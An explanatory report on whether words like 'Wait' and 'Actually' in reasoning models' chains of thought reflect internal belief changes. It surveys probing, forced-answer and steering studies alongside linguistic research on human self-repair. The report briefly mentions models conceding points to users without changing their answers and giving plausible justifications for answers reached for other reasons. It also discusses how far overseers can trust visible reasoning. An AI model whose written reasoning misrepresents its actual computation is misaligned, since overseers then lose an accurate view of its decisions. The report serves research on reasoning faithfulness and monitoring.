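# Whether Discourse Markers in Model Text Reveal Internal Belief Revision

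## The question, and how a model's belief is measured

Discourse markers are words and phrases that show how an utterance relates to what came before it, such as "but", "actually" or "wait". A correction marker, such as "Wait" or "Actually", signals that the speaker is rechecking or reversing their own earlier words. A concession marker, such as "You're right" or "admittedly", grants a point to someone else or to an opposing consideration. When people use such phrases, they have often changed their minds. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write them too, and researchers have begun to measure whether anything changes inside a model when it does so. The answer would help show how well a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind it. If a word reliably marked a change of mind, the people who oversee these systems could easily detect such changes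 from the text.

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report published in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek on models trained to reason at length before they answer. The report includes part of an attempt by an unfinished version of one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ for $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step and starts over from the original equation.

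Readers understandably took this for a change of mind. The words are those of a person who has just noticed something, and DeepSeek's own caption mentions the "anthropomorphic tone". *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own*, an article on the technology site BGR, said that the model stops when it realizes there may be a better option, and compared the text to hearing someone think aloud. BGR also wondered whether the developers had told the model to flag such moments. The prompt template in DeepSeek's report has no such instruction and specifies a reasoning process followed by an answer.

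R1-Zero's training encouraged the same reading. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, and the reward depended only on a correct final answer and the right format. Nobody gave it worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek counted the word "wait" during training and found it nearly absent at first, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and suddenly frequent after step 8,000. The model seemed to have learned by itself to reconsider. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that within days, several other projects reported the same moment in much smaller models.

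The excerpt is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model gives no answer before the marker, so it has none to reverse. After the marker, it repeats its earlier algebra. It squares the same equation and suggests squaring again, and then the excerpt ends. The excerpt therefore doesn't show whether anything changed inside the model at "Wait".

The rise in the frequency of "wait" is also a poor guide, because the word was there before the reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero on 500 mathematics problems and found "Aha" and "wait" already in its responses. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through 120 versions of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17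 of them "wait" still appeared less than once in 10,000 tokens (roughly, words). In the open model family OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a stage whose data included written-out reasoning.

So most models learn the word "wait" from text. It can still be meaningful, since people also learn it from others and use it for a purpose, but we can't argue that it must mean something because the model invented it. Models can also correct themselves without mentioning waiting or aha moments, as one did in a replication of DeepSeek's training described in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025).

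One response has been to define the aha moment by its results. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) counts one for a given problem and stage of training when three conditions hold: all earlier versions of the model mostly fail the problem, those versions rarely change strategy partway through, and at the current stage attempts with a change of strategy succeed more often than attempts in general. This definition is precise and testable, but it is based on accuracy. A model could revise its belief and be wrong both times, so studying belief revision requires a way to measure belief itself.

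### What a reasoning model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text so far at each layer. These vectors are its activations. The model uses the final vector at the newest token to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

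A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, before the final answer. The model samples the word "wait" in the same way as any other token in the trace. Once written, the word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it could influence the answer even if it carried no information about the state that produced it.

### Belief as a probability

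In this report, a model's belief is the probability that its internal state assigns to an answer or statement, as estimated by a stated method. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines belief by its function, as whatever guides the model's responses, whether or not the model in some sense holds it true.

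Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model has beliefs or, as a sceptic might argue, only a disposition to give different outputs to different prompts. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each case. The prompts called for a probability, a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the responses and tested whether it could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. It did much worse for weaker models. "Belief" is therefore useful for predicting how strong models respond, at least to yes-or-no questions, but less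 reliable for small models. Much of the research on correction markers uses small models because they take little compute to train and are open to inspection.

### Ways of estimating it

**Forced answering** means cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it under the name "early answering": they truncated each trace after every sentence and asked for the answer each time. On a question with four options, the researcher appends a prompt that ends the reasoning and opens an answer, then takes the logits $\ell_A,\dots,\ell_D$ for the four letters and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

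$$p_t(i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}$$

Here $t$ is the point of the cut and $i$ is one of the options. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), from Harvard University and the interpretability company Goodfire, compute it this way in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of two large reasoning models. The method interrupts the model where it would not have stopped, so the measurement may partly reflect the interruption. In two of the smaller models they tested, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The softmax also gives a distribution over the four letters even when some other continuation was more likely than any of them. Forced answering also cannot detect doubt about a step if that doubt doesn't change the answer.

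*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses a related measure that doesn't interrupt the reasoning. It defines the model's state after $k$ tokens of reasoning as the distribution of final answers given the trace so far, $p_k(y)=P(Y=y\mid q,c_{1:k})$, where $q$ is the question and $c_{1:k}$ is the reasoning already written. This distribution can be estimated by letting the model finish the trace many times and counting the answers. Doing so takes far more computation, and it measures which answers the model is likely to reach if it continues. For example, if a model would answer A if stopped now, but would nearly always find an error and answer B if allowed to continue, its forced answer is A and its predicted answer is B.

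A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the coming answer, from activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t+b)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the activation at one layer and one token, and the researcher fits the weights $W$ and $b$ on traces whose final answers are known. Probing does not interrupt the model's generation. But a linear probe reads only one token at a time, so it misses an answer that the model has stored at other tokens. Boppana and colleagues found that their best linear probe identified the final answer 31.85 percent of the time, when chance was about 25 percent. They therefore used attention probes, which combine many tokens. Any probe may also pick up information that the model never uses.

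The most direct method is **stated confidence**, which means asking the model how probable it thinks an answer is and taking the number it writes. Smolin and Wilder treat that number $a$ as a noisy reading of the hidden belief $z$ that is correct on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[a\mid z]=z$. For their best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, but for weak models it had much less. However, a stated probability is also text from the same model, so anyone who doubts that "Wait" reflects an internal change has a similar reason to doubt that "I am 70% sure" reflects an internal belief.

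**Steering** is an intervention. It adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see what behaviour changes. A common choice is a difference-in-means direction. The researcher collects activations from a set $M$ of positions just before a correction marker and from a set $N$ of ordinary positions, and subtracts the averages:

$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}h_t-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}h_t,\qquad h'_t=h_t+\alpha d$$

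The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model is steered. If a larger $\alpha$ makes "Wait" more frequent, the direction $d$ has some causal influence on the word. But $d$ may not represent doubt, because the positions in $M$ may differ from those in $N$ in other ways, such as by falling at the ends of sentences, and $d$ combines all the differences. Steering also does not measure belief, so a researcher must combine it with one of the other methods to find out whether the belief changed.

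### When a change counts as a shift

Written reasoning appears to change a model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked them for a probability based on each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

Small changes in a model's belief are common, and most don't last. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from the Qwen3 family of models. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three "transient flips" per trace, in which the answer changed and then changed back within three steps. They therefore count a new answer only once it has lasted for a set number of consecutive steps. Boppana and colleagues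 instead require a minimum change of 20 percent in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. A belief shift here means a change in probability between two points in the text that is larger than a stated threshold. Researchers choose that threshold, and if they set it lower, they will find more shifts both near markers and elsewhere.

### Three claims about "Wait"

Discussions of correction markers tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

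The uncertainty claim is that markers appear more often in traces where the model is unsure. A researcher can test it with only a confidence estimate and a length-adjusted count of markers for each trace. Even if the claim is true, markers might have nothing to do with any particular change of belief.

The timing claim, which is narrower, is that the marker appears at the moment a belief shifts. Testing it requires measuring the model's belief just before and just after each marker, and across similar stretches of text without a marker. A marker that coincides with a belief shift is a revision signal.

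The causal claim has two versions. In one, the belief shifts first and makes "Wait" more likely, so the word serves as a report of the shift. In the other, the word comes first and leads the model to recheck its work, which then shifts the belief. Even good timing data would not establish either version, because an error in the previous line could make both the word and the shift more likely without either influencing the other. Testing the claim requires experiments that change the word and measure the belief, or change the activations and count the markers.

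Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". This finding is about whole responses, but it is easy to misread as a claim about individual markers. *Reasoning Theater*, the plain-language account on Goodfire's site, adds that individual markers "do not reliably coincide with shifts in probe confidence". Both findings can be true, because a long, unsettled trace can contain ten markers and two large shifts, with no marker near either shift.

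### One word, three cases

Suppose a model is answering a question with options A to D. Partway through, it writes "Wait, let me check that again" and rechecks its last step. A researcher takes a forced-answer reading just before that sentence and another after the check. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | Before "Wait" (A / B / C / D) | After the check (A / B / C / D) | Entropy, in bits |
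|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.65 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.26 → 1.34 |
| Recheck | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.26 → 1.22 |
| Standing uncertainty | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.60 → 1.60 |

Only the reversal is belief revision. The fall of 0.45 in option A exceeds the threshold of 0.20, but the rise of 0.02 in the recheck does not. Yet the sentence that begins with "Wait" may be identical in all three cases.

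Rechecks that change nothing are common. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates reflections that confirm an already correct answer from those that correct a wrong one. Kou and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. At the end of one OLMo-3 reinforcement-learning run, the word followed 73.7 percent of the openings with an error and 25.4 percent of those without. Its appearance therefore clearly carries information about errors, though it also follows some correct openings.

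A model that is uncertain throughout can change its visible answer without revising its belief. If it drew an answer at random from the same distribution before and after the check, the two answers would differ about 62 percent of the time. A reader could see "A", then "Wait", then "B", even though the underlying probabilities had not changed.

The last column of the table shows entropy, which researchers often use to measure a model's uncertainty. The formula is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. With four options, it ranges from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro apply the same formula, up to the base of the logarithm, to the model's next-token probabilities and average it over the response. In the invented cases, entropy identifies standing uncertainty, where no belief changes, but hardly moves in the reversal, because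 the model ends up about as sure of B as it had been of A. The probability of the leading answer also misses the reversal if one ignores which answer is leading, since it only falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A study has to track the probability of a named option through the text to detect a reversal.

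## What correction and concession words tell a human listener

Readers take "Wait" as a sign of a changed mind because people often use it that way. Linguists have studied such words for decades, mostly in recorded conversation, and their findings support only part of this inference. Some of the words accompany a change in what the speaker knows. Others concern the listener's beliefs, and many corrections concern only the speaker's choice of words.

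### Whose belief changes

In her 1987 book *Discourse Markers*, Deborah Schiffrin described these expressions as bracketing units of talk, with their use depending on what comes before and after. Bruce Fraser defined them more narrowly, as expressions that signal how the segment they introduce relates to an earlier one. On both accounts, a marker adds little to the facts a sentence states. "It rained. We stayed in" and "It rained. So we stayed in" report the same two events, but the second presents staying in as a result of the rain.

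Diane Blakemore argued more specifically that "but", unlike most words, contributes an instruction about what to infer rather than a concept. Suppose Ana asks whether they should have lunch at the corner café, and Ben replies, "It's cheap, but it's full." With "and" instead of "but", the reply would state the same two facts. Ana may conclude from "cheap" that they should go, and Ben uses "but" to make her drop that conclusion. He never held it himself, so he hasn't revised a belief.

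"Oh" is much more closely connected to the speaker's own state. Heritage (1984) argued in *A change-of-state token and aspects of its sequential placement* that a person who says "oh" proposes that their knowledge or awareness has just changed. Clift (2001) transcribed a clear case in *Meaning in Interaction*. Gill says she believes that Lee, a Chinese friend, was born in England. Alice interrupts, "No she was born in Hong Kong actually." Gill answers, "Oh she was born in Hong Kong," and asks when the family came over.

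Heritage's word "proposes" matters because "oh" isn't a reflex. In *On the diversity of 'changes of state' and their indices* (Heritage, 2016), which looks back at this research, he grouped it with "ouch" and "brrr" as "response cries", a term the sociologist Erving Goffman defined as "signs meant to be taken to index directly the state of the transmitter". Speakers have to learn them, as they learn other words. Heritage nevertheless came to regard words like "oh" as "effectively indefeasible" indicators of some shift in the speaker, which means roughly that a speaker can't use one and cancel the suggestion that something has changed. That makes "oh" good evidence of what a speaker is claiming, but also useful for pretending. Someone who already knows about their surprise party can say "Oh!" and be believed.

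People say "oh" when they learn something, remember it, recognise it or accept a correction, so the word doesn't always signal a change of belief. Listeners use context and intonation to tell these uses apart. Finnish has several words for them, including "aa", "aijaa" and "ai nii".

"Actually" looks like a better model for "Wait", but people often use it to correct somebody else. In one of Clift's recordings, a radio presenter calls a listener Veronica, and she replies, "I'm Vanessa actually." In another, Lesley says to Carrie, "You don't off hand know Bodwin's number," and Carrie replies, "Yeah I've got it down here actually." Clift found that speakers put "actually" at the end of a remark to mark it as contrary to what the other person had said or seemed to expect. Smith and Jucker (2000) similarly treated "actually" as a marker of an apparent discrepancy between what two people in a conversation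 believe. Vanessa's "actually" fits both descriptions, and the presenter is the one who has to revise a belief.

At the start of a remark, "actually" can accompany a real reversal. Mary, who has persistent back pain, first says that she wouldn't qualify for a disabled parking sticker and that asking for one would be unfair. Adam then describes an aunt who has a sticker and whose condition varies. Mary cuts in with "Actually maybe I could". Later she says "That's an idea actually", with Adam talking over the final word, and then says that her doctor would probably give her a sticker. A count of "actually" that ignores its position would group these two uses together.

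Even Mary's case doesn't prove that a belief changed. Clift sets aside what speakers know as impossible to determine from recordings, and studies how they manage the conversation. This kind of research can establish what people publicly claim when they use a marker, but it has no separate measure of belief to compare with the claim.

### How people correct their own speech

Research on self-repair reveals more about the speaker's internal process. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed recordings of 53 Dutch-speaking adults, who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs. A typical one, in translation, was "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue".

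Such a repair has three phases. First, the speaker notices the trouble, here the word "left", and stops three syllables after it. The speaker then hesitates and may use an editing term such as "uh", "no" or "sorry". Finally, the speaker makes the repair, here by going back to "from" and replacing "left" with "pink".

Levelt describes the first phase as a loop. A speaker forms a message, finds words and grammar for it, and pronounces the result. Levelt argues that speakers have little or no access to the intermediate steps. They monitor their speech by understanding it, with the same abilities they use to understand other people, and they can do this both in inner speech and after speaking aloud. The monitor compares what they understood with what they meant to say and with general standards of correct speech. If the mismatch is large enough, the speaker notices it and can stop to fix it.

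Levelt sorted the repairs by what the speaker had apparently been checking:

| What the speaker repaired | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error, usually a wrong word | 399 | 42% |
| Wording that was correct but ambiguous, imprecise or out of step with earlier wording | 290 | 30% |
| Nothing visible (only a hesitation or a repeated word) | 236 | 25% |
| The choice of what to say at that point | 10 | 1% |
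| Unclassifiable | 24 | 2.5% |

Very little of this is belief revision. In a typical error, the speaker says "straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". Levelt allows that such a speaker might have misperceived the dot, but for many of the errors he thinks it more likely that the speaker had the right message and picked the wrong word. Speakers replaced the message itself in only ten repairs, often to describe the pattern in a different order. The task partly explains these numbers, because a person describing dots in plain view has little to change their mind about. People who argue or solve problems aloud would presumably revise their beliefs more. Still, a human speaker who says a fluent "no, sorry" is often correcting their wording rather than their opinion.

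The editing terms carry information about the kind of problem being repaired. Speakers used one in 62 percent of error repairs but in only 28 percent of repairs that just improved the wording. Their choice of term also varied with the kind of repair. Of the 20 uses of "nee" ("no"), 17 came in repairs of a wrong word and three in repairs of inappropriate wording. For "sorry", the counts were nine and two. "Dus" ("thus"), the most frequent term when speakers refined their wording, never occurred in an error repair.

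A listener who hears "no" during a repair has good reason to think that the speaker is retracting something. The absence of "no" is much weaker evidence that the speaker is not. The 17 uses of "no" cover only about 4 percent of the error repairs, and 38 percent of the error repairs had no editing term at all. Speakers also corrected only 218 of their 472 wrong colour names, or about 46 percent. If correction markers in model text worked the same way, an overseer could learn something from the markers that appear but would still miss most of the mistakes.

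Human listeners also get help from the speaker's voice. Levelt and Cutler (1983), in *Prosodic marking in speech repair*, pointed out that a speaker must make clear that something was wrong, where it was wrong and how to fix it. A noticeable change of intonation can help with this. Someone reading a model's reasoning trace has only the words to go on.

Even in people, the timing of a correction word is an uncertain guide to when the revision happened. Levelt proposed that speakers stop almost as soon as they detect trouble, though they tend to finish a word that is not itself wrong. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* tested this on 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers began the correction sooner after breaking off than any published model predicted, which suggests that people can plan a correction while they are still talking.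 A speaker may therefore have the new version ready before saying "no, sorry". This is a reason to look for a belief shift some distance before a marker as well as just after it.

### Signals and symptoms

The most frequent editing term in Levelt's recordings was "uh", which speakers said in 30 percent of repairs. They said it in 33 percent of the repairs where they broke off inside a wrong word, compared with 15 percent of those where they had gone on to later words. Levelt concluded that "uh" was closer to a sound people make when speech stops near trouble than to an ordinary word, and in a later book he called it a symptom.

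Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argued that "uh" and "um" are English words with conventional meanings, and that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one. In 50 British conversations, a further delay followed "um" 61 percent of the time and "uh" 29 percent of the time. They also cite an earlier experiment by Smith and Clark, in which 25 students answered general-knowledge questions such as "In which sport is the Stanley Cup awarded?" Students took 8.83 seconds on average to reach the answer when they began with "um", 2.65 seconds when they began with "uh", and 2.23 seconds when they used neither. While still searching for the answer, the students apparently had some idea of how long it would take.

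These numbers don't settle the dispute, because a harder search could simply cause a different noise, as a heavier load causes a different grunt. Clark and Fox Tree have better evidence in how speakers use the sounds. In one conversation, Helen has just finished an interview and says, "and now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer supplies "Tutor to Women Students". Helen seems to be asking for help with the sentence. Elsewhere, people use the same sound to keep their turn. *The Processing of Filled Pause Disfluencies in the Visual World* (Bailey and Ferreira, 2007) likewise lists several reasons for filled pauses, including discouraging interruption and gaining time to plan. A listener therefore can't infer a particular cause from the sound.

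Whether a marker is a symptom or a signal affects how far anyone can trust it. A symptom depends on its cause whether or not the speaker wants it to, but a listener may be wrong about what that cause is. A signal has a meaning that speaker and listener share, so a speaker can use it insincerely. On either view, the students' "um" indicates uncertainty, but a student who says "um" and then "hockey" has not abandoned an earlier answer.

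### Polite and feigned reversals

People sometimes concede a point for reasons other than being persuaded. Conversation analysts have observed a general preference for agreement, and Clift's recordings show how speakers soften a disagreement. In one, Mary asks Gus whether his family had help in the house when he was a child in Germany, and adds, "You probably did." Gus hesitates and says, "not very much actually", which rejects the guess without a plain "no". The same preference for agreement can lead an unconvinced dinner guest to say "You're right" and change the subject. Chat models also concede points to their users, and their wording alone is no better a guide than a person's to whether they have changed their answer.

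Classical orators staged corrections for effect. In the figure called epanorthosis, a speaker returns to something just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives an example from Cicero's first speech against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Cicero obviously knew where Catiline was before he started the sentence. The Roman rhetoric teacher Quintilian explained that feigned second thoughts make a speech seem simple and unprepared, so the speaker appears less calculating to a judge. The effect depends on the audience's experience of sincere corrections.

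Boggia argues that language models overuse this figure, especially in the form "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia counted such emphatic corrections in English texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's model Claude. In oratory, the models produced 33.5 per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models produced 1.3 and people 8.2. The other five genres with a human comparison showed no significant difference.

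In English, the evidence for overuse is limited to oratory, and even there it is weak. The comparison uses 17 short passages of model text and 19 of human text, and the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. The count covers phrases of the form "not X but Y" and leaves out "wait" and "actually", so it can't show whether reasoning models use correction markers too often.

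In a second experiment, in Italian, models overused the figure in argument as well as in oratory. Claude models produced 56.9 of these corrections per 10,000 words in argumentative essays, compared with about 12 for humans. When Boggia added a one-line instruction to write affirmatively, the models used about 70 percent fewer of them in speeches and argumentative essays. If a model can drop most of its corrections on request, it probably wasn't using them to report discoveries made while writing. This conclusion about rhetorical corrections may not apply to a "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, which can precede a recheck that affects the answer.

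### From speakers to models

In people, self-correction depends on a monitoring process, although discourse markers are incomplete evidence of what that process has found. A reasoning model, by contrast, learned "wait" from text, much of it edited before anyone else saw it, and developers then trained the model mostly to reach correct answers. Neither kind of training directly rewards a model for reporting its own state accurately.

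Boggia concludes from this that there is "no internal module that fires on 'wait'" and no representation of changing one's mind. The paper doesn't examine any model's activations, so this is a conjecture about something researchers can measure. Boggia accepts that "wait" can improve an answer by making alternative lines of reasoning more probable in the text that follows.

A more careful argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, published in 1975. Grice proposed that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them, and he set out what cooperation involves in four groups of maxims:

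- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers are being cooperative, which lets them infer more than the words state. Clark and Fox Tree use this assumption to explain how people interpret "um". The listener asks why the speaker is saying it now, and takes the obvious reason to be part of the message. Listeners presumably interpret "wait" in a similar way. They assume a cooperative speaker has a reason to say it, and conclude that the speaker has noticed something.

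Boppana and colleagues, whose probe experiments compare such phrases with a model's internal confidence, doubt that reasoning models are cooperative speakers in this sense. They argue that training rewards a standard reasoning model for the outcome, so any cooperation with a reader is incidental. Relevance and truth usually help a model reach the right answer, so training tends to favour them. Economy and clarity matter much less, because a long and obscure trace can still end in a correct answer. This would explain why traces generally stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods, but are very long and don't show that the model settled on its answer early. They add that the argument is less good at explaining another kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model gives a plausible justification for an answer it reached for other reasons.

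Human listeners take "Wait" as a sign that something prompted it, but if superfluous words have little or no downside for a model, its "Wait" is weak evidence of that. The maxim of Quality may also be a less reliable guide here than it is for algebra, because a false equation can ruin the final answer, while a false "Wait, I made a mistake" may lead only to a needless recheck. Training on outcomes could therefore keep a model's mathematics mostly accurate while doing very little to make its remarks about itself accurate.

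"Wait" can still be meaningful, because learning to predict text can tie a word to an internal state. If "wait" follows mistakes more often than correct steps in the training text, a model can predict it better by computing whether the last step looks wrong. The word would then depend on an internal state that differs between correct and incorrect steps. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, "wait" appeared far more often after an opening with an inserted arithmetic error than after a correct one, which fits this account.

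According to Levelt's theory, speakers catch their errors by understanding their own speech. If so, they don't need a privileged view of how they produced it, and the comparison with language models is closer than it first appears. A model can do something comparable, because it processes its own earlier text with the same network it uses for everyone else's. Boggia points out that a model also resembles a speaker more than a writer in that it can't delete a word before the reader sees it, so any correction it makes is visible.

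The main difference between the human and model cases is what the words are checked against. Levelt's speakers check theirs against an intended message as well as general standards, but a model could recognise a faulty line of algebra using general standards alone. It could also predict that a writer would say "Wait" at that point without holding the belief the writer is about to give up, just as a novelist keeps track of a character's mistake without ever believing it. A model might likewise register an error in its text without changing the probability it gives to the final answer. In that case, "Wait" would depend on a real internal state, as it does in people, but would not be a revision signal.

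## Correction words compared with answers and accuracy

The easiest way to study correction markers is to count them and check whether the answers are correct. This requires a visible reasoning trace but no access to the model's activations. The results are mainly evidence about whether markers accompany uncertainty. They tell us less about belief revision, because accuracy doesn't measure it directly.

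### "Wait" in correct and incorrect traces

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured how readily a model writes a word rather than how often it does. Markers tend to open a new paragraph, so they looked at the token after each paragraph break and averaged the probability that the model gave to each word there. For a trace $X$ with paragraph breaks at positions $I_X$, the score of a word $w$ is

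$$\bar p_X(w)=\frac{1}{|I_X|}\sum_{i\in I_X}p(x_{i+1}=w)$$

The study used 230 questions from the competition mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH-500 and the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. The three models in the table share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained R1-32B (full name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) on about 800,000 examples. s1.1-32B was trained on only about 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen team trained QwQ-32B on much more data but did not disclose the amount.

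| Word after a paragraph break | R1-32B, correct / incorrect | s1.1-32B, correct / incorrect | QwQ-32B, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% / 25.8% | 8.2% / 10.5% | not among the words listed |
| Alternatively | 3.7% / 9.0% | 10.3% / 18.4% | 7.8% / 17.8% |
| Therefore | 4.1% / 1.6% | 5.9% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.6% |

In R1-32B, "Wait" was much more probable in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In s1.1-32B the difference was small, and in QwQ-32B "Wait" was not among the words that best separated correct from incorrect traces, although "Alternatively" was. These probabilities also depend heavily on which positions in the text are measured. In R1-32B's correct traces, "Wait" averages 15.4 percent after paragraph breaks, 2.15 percent after full stops, and 0.03 percent over all positions.

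Hwang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They compared these ratings with the gap between the summed probabilities of words that go with correct answers, such as "Therefore", and words that go with incorrect ones, such as "Wait". The correlation was 0.99 for R1-32B and between 0.80 and 0.91 for the other models. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because the scale sorts traces into a few levels. When the researchers instead calculated confidence from the token probabilities in each trace, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.72. The relationship is still clear, but it supports the uncertainty claim for a group of words rather than for "Wait" alone.

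### The trouble with hard questions

Hard questions make a model produce more correction words and more wrong answers. Correction words and errors would then be correlated across a set of questions even if, on any one question, a correction word carried no information about the answer.

This effect can be large. In an invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. On the easy question, 20 traces contain "Wait", and 90 percent of the answers are right whether or not the word appears. On the hard question, 80 traces contain it, and 30 percent of the answers are right either way. Pooling the two gives 42 percent accuracy for traces with "Wait" and 78 percent for traces without it, a 36-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

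The comparison in *Oops, Wait* pools traces from different questions in this way, so some unknown part of the difference between 15.4 and 25.8 percent reflects difficulty. The remedy is to sample many traces for each question and compare them with one another. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for ten reasoning models, with 16 traces per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. If $m_{qi}$ is some measure of trace $i$ on question $q$, and $c_{qi}$ is 1 when its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, they computed

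$$r=\mathrm{corr}\left(m_{qi}-\bar m_q,\;c_{qi}-\bar c_q\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the traces for that question. Subtracting the averages removes everything that the traces share, including the question's difficulty. In the invented example, $r$ would be zero.

Their three main measures were the length of the trace, the fraction of steps in abandoned attempts and the review ratio. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters that fall in review, meaning text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier material without advancing the solution. To measure it, they cut each trace at phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively", and a language model labelled each piece as progress or review. The labels agreed with human ones 90 percent of the time. For most of the models, traces with more review were less accurate than other traces for the same question, so the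 difficulty of the question doesn't explain the whole association. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in mathematics when it reviewed more, and some DeepSeek models sometimes did too on easier problems.

Feng and colleagues single out the fraction of abandoned steps as the key measure, and it predicted errors more consistently. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts. A higher fraction was associated with lower accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. The same marker should therefore be interpreted differently when it opens a brief check than when it ends a long failed attempt.

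Traces for the same question can still differ in whether they contain an early slip, which can cause both a lot of reviewing and a wrong answer. From 64 traces per problem, Feng and colleagues chose the one with the smallest fraction of abandoned steps. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. They call this causal evidence, but choosing a trace doesn't change anything in it, so the result mainly confirms that the measure predicts accuracy.

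In their second experiment, they took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted an abandoned attempt, and let the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 went on to reach a correct answer 9.7 percent of the time with the last abandoned attempt left in place and 23.8 percent with it deleted. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 16.5 and 27.3 percent. Failed attempts apparently keep influencing a model after it has written that it is dropping them. But part of the improvement may come from selecting traces that ended in wrong answers. Any later stretch of such a trace is likely to contain some of what went wrong, so restarting from an earlier point should help to some degree whatever the deleted passage was.

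### Changes of strategy in a million traces

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, whose strict definition of an "aha moment" appeared earlier, ran the most extensive study of accuracy. They trained small models by reinforcement learning and saved versions along the way. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The smallest model worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a car's way, while the larger two worked only on MATH-500. Each saved version answered every problem eight times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token). Altogether, the models produced more than a million traces.

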